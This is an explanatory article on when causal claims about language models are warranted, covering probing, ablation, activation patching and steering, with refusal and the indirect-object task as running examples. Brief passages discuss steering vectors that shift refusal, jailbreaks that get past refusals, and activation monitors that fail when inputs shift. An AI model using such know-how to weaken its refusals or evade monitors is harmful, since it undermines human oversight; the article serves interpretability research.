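# When causal claims about language models are warranted: internal mechanisms and inputs

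## What counts as a cause in a language model: the basic terms

Causal inference is the study of what would happen under an intervention, such as giving a patient a drug or enrolling a worker in a training course. Researchers now apply its vocabulary to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of this work concerns a model's internals. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained model produces its output, write that one part of a model "mediates" a behaviour, or that another "controls" whether the model refuses a request. Other work concerns inputs. For example, a researcher changes a patient's gender in a case description and reports that the change alters the model's diagnosis. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers who use such verbs are making claims about causal influence. Whether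 the experiments support those claims depends on how the models work and on a few definitions that statisticians settled long before language models existed.

### The model and a running example

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a language model's basic training task as predicting the most probable next token after a given stretch of text.

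Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work adopts. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

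Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens: it takes in the streams at its own position and at earlier positions, mixes them according to weights it computes on the spot, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network) works on each position separately. If $x$ stands for the streams entering a layer and $h_1, h_2, \dots$ for its heads, the layer computes

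$$x' = x + \sum_j h_j(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Each attention head or MLP layer is a component of the model. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position.

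A language model's computation is a causal diagram. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats it as a graph whose arrows run from the input through the model's components to the output, and calls anything that carries influence along the way a mediator. The arrows only go up through the layers and forward through the text, since no attention head can draw on a later token. The model's code specifies this graph, whereas an epidemiologist has to argue for theirs. The full graph is far too large for anyone to read directly, so researchers look for a smaller graph inside it.

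The example used throughout for internal mechanisms is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which an English reader expects to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences of this form. They chose the task partly because a short rule solves it: give the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads.

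Their main outcome was the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The softmax divides both names' probabilities by the same total, so the difference has a direct reading:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}.$$

Over 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name was more likely than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its mean probability was only 49%. Other tokens, such as "the" or "her", also receive probability, and the logit difference ignores them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores the same model on the same task by plain accuracy and reports 79.7%. A researcher who finds that some change "affects performance on the task" therefore has to specify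 which of these quantities changed.

### Treatments, potential outcomes and confounders

The treatment in an experiment is the thing the experimenter changes, and the outcome is the quantity the experimenter measures afterwards. With the Mary and John sentence, the treatment could be an edit to the text (the second "John" becomes "Mary") or a change inside the model (the output of one attention head becomes zero). Write $T = 1$ for the changed version and $T = 0$ for the unchanged one. Each unit, in this case a sentence, then has two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the value the outcome would take if somebody set the treatment to 1, and $Y(0)$ the value it would take if somebody set it to 0. If the logit difference were 3 for the original sentence and −2 for the edited one, the effect on that sentence would be −5. The average treatment effect is the mean of such differences over a population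 of units:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

The idea of potential outcomes goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) explains that a patient either takes a drug or does not, so at least one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The usual way around it is to compare a treated group with an untreated one, which works only if the groups are otherwise alike.

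*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical web forum where each post carries a male or a female icon, and the owners want to know whether the female icon reduces the number of likes a post gets. If the male icon is the default, mainly experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts, then experience is a confounder. It varies with the treatment (the icon) and also affects the outcome (likes), so the icon and likes are correlated even if the icon has no effect.

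Suppose experienced users write 100 posts that get 20 likes each, and newcomers write 100 posts that get 10 likes each, regardless of the icon. The female icon appears on 60 of the experienced users' posts and 20 of the newcomers' posts. Female-icon posts then average 17.5 likes and male-icon posts average 13.3. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that the female icon adds about four likes, although the icon has no effect.

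The owners could fix this by flipping a coin for each post's icon, which cuts the link between experience and icon. Or, if they have a record of who is experienced, they could compare like with like inside each group and then average:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_L\{\mathbb{E}(Y \mid T=1, L) - \mathbb{E}(Y \mid T=0, L)\},$$

where $L$ stands for the recorded confounders. Within each group the difference is zero, so the formula returns zero, as it should. It does so only under assumptions. $L$ has to cover every confounder. Both icons have to occur in every group, a condition called positivity, because a group with no female icons offers nothing to compare.

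The formula also requires the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which has two parts. First, one unit's outcome must not depend on other units' treatments. Vaccines violate this condition because a vaccinated neighbour lowers the risk for unvaccinated people, an effect statisticians call interference. Second, each treatment value must have only one version that matters. If red and blue female icons attract different numbers of likes and nobody recorded the colour, "the effect of the female icon" has no single value. Feder and colleagues add that assigning the icon by coin flip does not solve this second problem, because the coin flip determines who gets the icon but not its colour.

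The estimand is the quantity a study is trying to learn, such as the ATE above, not the procedure used to estimate it. Identification concerns the assumptions under which the available evidence determines the estimand's value. Schomaker (2020), in *Regression and Causality*, treats identification as a separate step that comes before estimation. In the forum example, experience was not recorded, so a million more posts would only make the wrong answer more precise. According to Joshi and colleagues, most interpretability papers never state a causal estimand. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind such claims.

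### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions about cause into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower level is not enough by itself to answer a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate all three levels with refusal, which is when a model declines to answer a harmful request.

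At the level of association, a researcher asks whether certain activations go along with refusal. She collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations $h$ at some layer predict the refusals $y$ (whether $P(y \mid h) \neq P(y)$). A layer's activations can predict refusal without the layer having any part in producing it. An earlier layer could encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal, just as experience drove both the icon and the likes.

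Intervention needs its own notation because "the outcome when $T$ is 1" can mean two things. $P(Y \mid T=1)$ describes the cases where $T$ happened to be 1, while $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(T=1))$ describes what happens when somebody sets $T$ to 1, whatever it would otherwise have been. In the invented forum, posts that happen to have the female icon average 17.5 likes, but giving every post the female icon would yield an average of 15, the same as giving every post the male one. Wang, Richardson and Robins define the operation in terms of equations, where $\mathrm{do}(T=t)$ replaces the equation that determines $T$ with the constant $t$ and leaves all the other equations alone. The assumption that the other equations stay the same is called autonomy. It can fail outside computers, for example when patients change their habits because they know they are on the drug.

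For refusal, the intervention is to overwrite $h$ with a chosen value and compare refusal rates before and after. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues stress that the layer may still not be the only route to refusal, and that the effect may vanish on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

A counterfactual question concerns one occasion. For example, if a prompt got past a model's defences, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse it? Wang, Richardson and Robins use a borrowed example of a bet to show how this differs from a question about an intervention. Someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and the player calls heads and loses. As an intervention, calling heads instead of tails has an average effect of zero, since either call wins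 half the time. But given that the coin came down tails, calling tails would have won the player $10,000.

A language model that picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, involves chance just as the coin does. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes a simple semantics in which a counterfactual answer comes from running the model again on the changed input, regardless of what it produced the first time. In the bet, this would mean flipping the coin again. Joshi and colleagues instead require the researcher to infer the conditions behind the original run and hold them fixed while the change takes effect. As far as chance is concerned, the disagreement matters little for the logit difference, because the model computes its logits before it picks a token.

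Four methods supply most of the evidence about internals:

- Probing trains a small classifier, the probe, to read a property off a model's activations.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average output.
- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another input, for instance the Mary and John sentence with the names swapped.
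- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Probing only observes, so on its own it yields associations. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions.

### Why causal inference is still hard when the model is open

These experiments look much easier than clinical trials. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists things that researchers can do with artificial networks but neuroscientists cannot do with brains: record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, return later to exactly the same neurons, and switch any of them off. The fundamental problem of causal inference barely arises, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the model with and without the change and observe both $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$. A confounder cannot influence which sentences get the treatment, since the experimenter gives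 it to all of them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) similarly observes that the identifying assumptions usually hold by construction in controlled experiments where each unit is a whole training run.

But the same essay counts separating correlation from causation among the hardest problems in the work. Olah's example is a neuron in an image model that responds to dog heads. The neuron may detect the head, only an ear, fur that parts in a certain way, or something else that tends to appear in pictures of dogs. Nobody knows everything a neuron might detect, so researchers also cannot list every hypothesis and rule them out one by one.

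Specifying which estimand the experiment identifies resolves the puzzle. Rerunning the model with a particular edit measures, with almost no error, the effect of that edit on a particular outcome for a particular set of prompts. The published claim is usually about something else, and it can differ from what the experiment measures in three ways.

Causal claims about language models are often about concepts, but the experiments change vectors or strings. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that reads clinical notes from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. Its users want to know whether the prediction would change if the hospital were different and the diagnosis the same. The quantity of interest is $f(X(z))$, where $f$ is the classifier and $X(z)$ is the note that the other hospital would have produced. The classifier is quick to run, but $X(z)$ does not exist, and a researcher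 who rewrites a real note to stand in for it has to decide, phrase by phrase, what belongs to "the hospital" and what to the patient. This is the SUTVA problem of versions again. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with "the effect of obesity" on heart disease, a standard example of an ill-defined treatment, because people can stop being obese through diet, surgery or illness, and these have different effects on the heart.

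Joshi and colleagues consider an edit inside the model that adds a steering vector, which reliably pushes the model towards refusal or politeness. The experiment establishes that adding the vector shifts the behaviour. It does not establish that the experimenter has found an internal variable for refusal, because the vector may combine several concepts and other vectors may work equally well.

Claims about how a model normally works sometimes rest on experiments that alter its activations. In a well-known case that Beckmann and Queloz recount, researchers at Anthropic found a feature, a direction in the activations of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded strongly and specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude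 that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits to generate its output". It seems beyond doubt that the feature is a lever. It is harder to tell from this experiment whether the system exploits it, because the feature does not reach ten times its normal maximum in ordinary use. Showing what it contributes at ordinary values, such as when a tourist asks for directions to the bridge, requires separate evidence.

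Autonomy strictly holds here, in that the later layers keep their weights, but those layers may respond to an unfamiliar input in ways they never respond to a familiar one. Joshi and colleagues warn that the measured effect can therefore reflect the procedure as well as the variable, including where a patch came from or how strongly the experimenter applied it.

The average treatment effect (ATE) is an average over some population, here a population of prompts. For the Mary and John task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of the average for those templates, but a claim about how GPT-2 small identifies who receives what in general has a different estimand, because it covers a much wider range of English. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic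 Interpretability* (2024), which tests the task on variants such as sentences that also repeat the indirect object's name, found only a small amount of earlier work that had tested a mechanism on prompts outside the format in which researchers discovered it.

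## Why finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it

Researchers draw three different claims from an accurate probe. A property is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the activations. The model uses the property if its output depends on the part of the activations that carries it, over the range of values that ordinary inputs produce. And the property is manipulable if some change to the activations shifts the behaviour in the intended direction. With $z$ for the property, $h$ for the activations and $Y$ for the outcome, two of these are easy to write down:

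$$\text{decodable: } P(z \mid h) \neq P(z), \qquad \text{manipulable: } \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := h + v)] \neq \mathbb{E}[Y] \text{ for some vector } v.$$

Use has no formula this short, because the researcher first has to establish which part of $h$ carries $z$.

Harmfulness can be decodable from a model's activations, and a "harmfulness direction" can control refusal, even though the model does not use harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. In an invented example, a model's activation is two numbers, $h = (z + n,\; n)$. Here $z$ is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and $n$ is +3 for a long prompt and −3 for a short one. Harmful prompts are as likely to be long as harmless ones. A probe can recover $z$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. Suppose the later layers refuse whenever the first number is above zero. That number is 4 or 2 for long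 prompts and −2 or −4 for short ones, so the model refuses every long prompt and no short one, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Only the first number's average differs between harmful and harmless prompts, so the "harmfulness direction" given by the difference in averages changes only that number. Adding 5 to the first number makes the model refuse every prompt.

### Refusal at each of Pearl's levels

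For refusal in a real model, Joshi and colleagues spell out which claims each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer (association) | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Overwriting or steering the layer changes refusal rates (intervention) | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
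| For one prompt that got past the defences, a particular change would have produced a refusal (counterfactual) | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first row is stricter than many readers will expect, since "the model represents refusal here" sounds like a restatement of the probe's result. Joshi and colleagues treat these as different claims because a probe cannot distinguish between two models with the same dividing line in their activations, even if one model uses the property and the other only produces it as a by-product of something else it computes.

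A steering test can succeed even if the model's own refusals do not depend on the quantity that the steering vector changed, as the two-number model shows. Evidence that the same vector works on other kinds of prompts and does not change unrelated behaviour would make it more plausible that the refusals do depend on that quantity.

According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching alone does not answer the counterfactual question, because it changes the activation without first inferring the conditions behind the original run. A refusal is sampled text, so those conditions include the random draws that picked each token.

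### What the probe learns by itself

A high score can also come from the probe's own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check called a control task. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The control version gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. No language model has learned these tags, so the idea is that a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

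Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective, and that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but those on the second were substantially more selective, so it is unclear which layer better represents parts of speech.

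Later researchers agreed that probing needs a control but disputed Hewitt and Liang's control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag, and the task hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations contain no information about a random task, because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually encode the word.

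Another baseline is how well someone could predict the outcome without looking inside the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, for example when the developer demands a data format and the user asks for prose. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted which side would win with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes). A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side gave which one reached 80%. Using the activations therefore added 17 points over this baseline, much less than the probe's 47-point margin over chance.

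Such controls test whether the information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes can recover properties irrelevant to the model's task. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives two reasons for caution: a probe for part of speech may instead detect word frequency, which correlates with it, and later layers may never use the property.

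The same gap affects automatic descriptions of features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A language model then looks at texts on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "references to coffee". The description scores well if it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that such descriptions can score well even on randomly initialised transformers, which have had no training and can do nothing useful. This is less strange than it sounds, because different words produce different activations in a random network too, and a feature can track a word there. The score measures how a feature relates to the input. It involves no intervention, and no output of the model enters into it. (Different dictionaries can also fit the same activations,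 a separate problem that belongs with the search for mechanisms.)

### Readable properties that steering does not move

Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested each of the three claims separately in *Representation Without Control*. They studied the realization effect, the finding that human gamblers tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after they have settled up. They gave the model Gemma 3 4B 756 matched pairs of scenarios, one with an open position and one with a closed one, and subtracted the mean activation at layer 18 for the open scenarios from the mean for the closed ones. The resulting direction also separated open from closed scenarios in prompts that another model had written.

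When the model had to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, a one-standard-deviation increase in its activations along the direction was associated with a wager 84 francs higher. But the scenarios also differed in subject, size of the amounts and whether they described a gain or a loss, and these features were confounders, as experience was in the forum example. With controls for them and for the source of the prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Steering along the direction raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs at every positive strength, but steering in the opposite direction also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case.

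This null result does not show that the model ignores whether a position is open. The vector may be the wrong one, or the layer may be too early or too late. Gemma's wagers also did not follow the human pattern to begin with, so there may have been little for the vector to control. Walsh and Barkett checked the vector by having the model label each scenario as open or closed. Steering raised the share of "closed" answers from 14% to 20%, so the vector had some effect, but the model's accuracy stayed close to chance. Some prompts in this check mistakenly contained the instruction twice, and the researchers treat it as diagnostic only.

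In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but when small amounts of steering were applied along the probe's direction, the model's answers did not change consistently with the amount. This is weak evidence that the model does not use the information. Without steering, the model never answered truthfully in the tested condition, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

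Whether steering works also depends on the layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested Gemma-2-2B on simple completions such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". A trained probe classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word. The logit lens did predict steering success. It applies the model's final conversion from residual stream to logits at an intermediate layer, to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Across 24 concepts and five models, the best logit-lens accuracy for a concept correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how strongly steering could affect that concept. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models and stays above 0.8 on the larger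 ones.

Billa's early-layer result is weak evidence about whether the model uses the property. Everything the late layers receive comes through the early ones, so the model depends on information there. But later layers still have to transform that information, and a simple difference between two averages does not reproduce its early form. A failed steering test shows that this vector does not steer the model at this layer, which is not enough to show that the model does not use the property.

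### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

In the two-number model, the perfect probe gives the second number a weight of −1 to cancel out prompt length, although that number contains nothing about harmfulness. Adding the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, to the activation therefore changes the apparent length along with the harmfulness. If later layers compute a refusal score from the first number alone, adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the score by 0.71, while adding one of the same length along the mean difference, $(1, 0)$, raises it by 1. But the mean difference is a much worse probe, because a single cut-off on the first number can sort at most three quarters of the prompts correctly.

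Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in three real models, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They constructed a series of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a larger $\lambda$ gives that variation less weight. In the two-number model the formula yields $(9 + \lambda, -9)$, which is close to the probe's direction when $\lambda$ is small and approaches the direction of the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. A stronger push has larger effects of every kind, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally.

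The best directions for probing differed from the best directions for steering, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes ranked a random example with the property above a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, but for sentiment it steered about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether it will also steer the model well.

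Conflicts between developer and user give a more extreme example. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in 13.2% of coherent responses on the four conflicts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used for steering. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%, although no single probe raised it above 26% at a somewhat lower strength. Counting only coherent responses was essential because under one setting the model appeared to follow the developer 27.6% of the time, while 98.3% of its responses were repetition loops.

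Even perfect accuracy in a probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained probes for ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and snow, on four models. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on test data. Used as steering vectors, however, the probes generally did worse than directions from the logit lens and needed larger edits to get the topic into the text. The researchers attribute this to accidental correlations in the training sentences. Asking the model to write about the topic beat all the methods that edited activations when the coherence of the text was also counted.

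Sometimes the same direction can both detect a behaviour and control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Gemma 2-2B puts unwanted formatting marks around its data output. A single direction detected the marks and, when added to the activations, removed them from every response, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The model's activations also perfectly separated questions about invented places from questions about real ones, but adding the difference between the average activations for the two groups made the model invent more answers. Another detecting direction, based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

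Researchers often summarise such results with the cosine between the detecting and steering directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For invented places it was 0.12. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 between directions that detect which values a response emphasises and directions that steer it, and concludes that detection and control occupy different subspaces. Galeone and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this number. Many different directions can detect the same property, and two perfect detectors of invented places had a cosine of 0.11 with each other. The formatting behaviour was fully steerable, but a second direction for it, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. A behaviour can therefore be easy to steer even when the cosine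 is low, and researchers have to run the intervention to find out whether it is.

Successful steering also needs controls. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) calls for three: the vector raises the target relative to a comparison concept, the comparison concept's own vector reverses the effect, and random vectors have no effect. Sadeghi and Becker showed why the random vectors matter when they steered three models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions where a model had given inconsistent wrong answers, their vector raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while random vectors with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Unstable answers change under almost any intervention, so some of the apparent control over a concept comes from this general instability.

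### Removing a property to test for use

Steering adds something to a model, but a more direct test of whether the model uses a property is to remove it and check whether the behaviour suffers. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a version of this test called amnesic probing, in which they removed the information a probe had identified and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Decodability is Not Causality*, how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

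Tiwari and colleagues applied the idea to single features. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give false "True" or "False" answers to factual statements, and used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for truth into features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also at the top of the other. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

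Some of this contrast follows from the design, since features counted as shared only if they showed an influence on the answer. The gap also narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. It is more informative that removing the features most important to the probe had little effect on the answer, even though it shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared features did. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts.

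Removal has a confound of its own, which the two-number model makes visible. To delete a direction $u$ of length 1, a researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

With the perfect probe's direction, $u = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the activation $(z + n,\; n)$ becomes

$$h' = \left(n + \tfrac{z}{2},\; n + \tfrac{z}{2}\right).$$

Harmfulness is still present, even though the old probe now returns zero for every prompt. Each number contains half of $z$, including the second, which contained none before, and a new probe would get three quarters of the prompts right. If the behaviour persists, the researcher may wrongly infer that the model never used harmfulness. Deleting the first number instead gives $(0, n)$, which removes harmfulness completely but also removes a copy of the prompt's length. If the behaviour then changes, the loss of either one could be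 the reason.

Canby and colleagues call these two requirements completeness and selectivity. A removal is complete if nothing of the target property remains, and selective if it leaves other properties intact. They treat the two as competing aims, since a more thorough removal tends to affect other properties more. In their position paper on undisclosed assumptions, Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind probing with ablation: the removal is complete, the property sits in a small part of the activations, and any change in behaviour reflects only that property.

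Real models can also represent a property in several places. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a single direction reliably changed the language that various models wrote in. Removing that direction had strong effects in some settings but did not completely erase the output language. The paper concludes that the direction is one useful part of a broader representation. A researcher could have underrated the direction after running only the removal, or mistaken it for the whole mechanism after running only the addition.

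### Locating a fact and editing it

Even a sound intervention may not tell researchers what they need to know. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that locates where a model retrieves a fact. A researcher runs a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", garbles the name so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the original activations at one layer after another to see where the answer comes back. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the results do not predict which layer's weights are best to edit to change the fact.

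Tracing and editing are different interventions, so they estimate different effects. Tracing estimates the effect of $\mathrm{do}(h_\ell)$, which sets the activations at layer $\ell$ during one run. Editing performs $\mathrm{do}(\theta_\ell)$, which changes that layer's weights for all runs. Tracing shows that restoring a layer's activations is enough to bring back the old answer. An edit has to insert a new answer that the rest of the model will use, and a different layer may work better for that. Choosing a layer to edit therefore requires comparing the effects of edits at different layers.

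### When prediction is enough

Probes can still be useful in applications that never intervene on the activations. For example, a monitor that reads a model's activations and alerts a human when a harmful answer seems likely only has to predict that answer. The activations need not cause the harmful answer, because the human blocks the answer rather than changing the activations. The perfect detector of invented places in Galeone and colleagues' experiment would be valuable as a monitor even though it makes a poor steering vector. In 2025, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues defended a similarly pragmatic approach, proposing to judge methods by their results on well-chosen test tasks that stand in for the real goal.

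Researchers can also use a probe to choose when to intervene and a different vector to make the intervention. In their abstention experiment on LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker steered the model only on questions that a probe had flagged. This kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors and reduced the loss of correct answers to needless abstention from 7 to 2 percentage points. Using the probe helped less in Gemma, where steering had lost few correct answers to begin with.

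A monitor does need the association to stay the same. In the invented forum, posts with the female icon averaged 17.5 likes and the others 13.3, so a site owner could have used the icon to forecast likes. If all newcomers then switched to the female icon, posts with that icon would average 13.75 likes and the others 20. The owner's forecast would favor the posts that get fewer likes, even though the icon never affected likes. Tests on data from before the switch would not have revealed this problem.

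Joshi and colleagues argue, in reply to the pragmatic view, that success on a test task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail later. They point to probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. Their argument implies that whoever deploys a monitor should say which inputs it has been trained or tested on and keep checking its error rate as the inputs change, but it does not require every monitor to have a causal justification. Whether features with a causal role also predict better on new inputs is a separate, empirical question.

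## Confounding in text: edits that change more than the thing being tested

Researchers can also test for causes by editing a model's input, rather than its activations, and measuring how the output changes. These experiments work on any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders cannot read. But changing a patient's gender in a prompt, for example, requires changing words, and the new words can differ from the old ones in other ways that affect the output.

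### Comparing texts without editing them

The simplest approach is to compare existing texts without editing them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how sentiment affects the scores from a reward model, which rates chatbot responses so that developers can use the scores to train other models. She could run film reviews through it and subtract the average score of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) warns that the negative reviews may also have more typos and sloppier formatting. If positive sentiment adds 1.0 to the score, typos subtract 0.5, and typos occur in 60% of negative reviews but only 20% of positive ones, the difference is 1.2. Typos are a confounder here, as experience was in the forum example. Even if the reward model ignored sentiment, it would seem to favour positive reviews by 0.2.

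Whether 1.2 is the wrong answer depends on which effect is being estimated. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes two. The natural effect of an attribute includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, as optimism tends to come with humour in film scripts. The isolated effect is the effect of the attribute alone, with the rest of the text following the same distribution whether or not the attribute is present. Claims that a model is sensitive to sentiment or biased by gender are usually about the isolated effect.

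Attributes of a text also look different from the writer's side and the reader's. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, consider whether polite complaints get faster replies. The intervention that makes clear sense is on the writer, whom an experimenter could tell to write politely. But the reply comes from a reader, who forms an impression of the complaint's politeness, topic and length and acts on that. With $T$ for the politeness the writer intends and $\tilde T$ for the politeness the reader perceives, there are two estimands:

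$$\psi_{\text{writer}} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(T=0)], \qquad \psi_{\text{reader}} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde T=0)].$$

Pryzant and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, ordinary records of complaints and replies identify the effect of perceived politeness, and that this effect equals the effect of intended politeness. The text must contain every confounder, readers must perceive politeness exactly when writers intend it, and the complaint's other perceived qualities must never fully determine whether it is polite.

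When the reader is a language model, the first condition is easier to meet. A customer service agent may know a customer from earlier calls, but the model's output depends only on the prompt and, if it samples its tokens, on chance. The second condition is harder to meet. A researcher who replaces "he" with "she" intends to change only the patient's gender, but the output depends on everything in the new wording.

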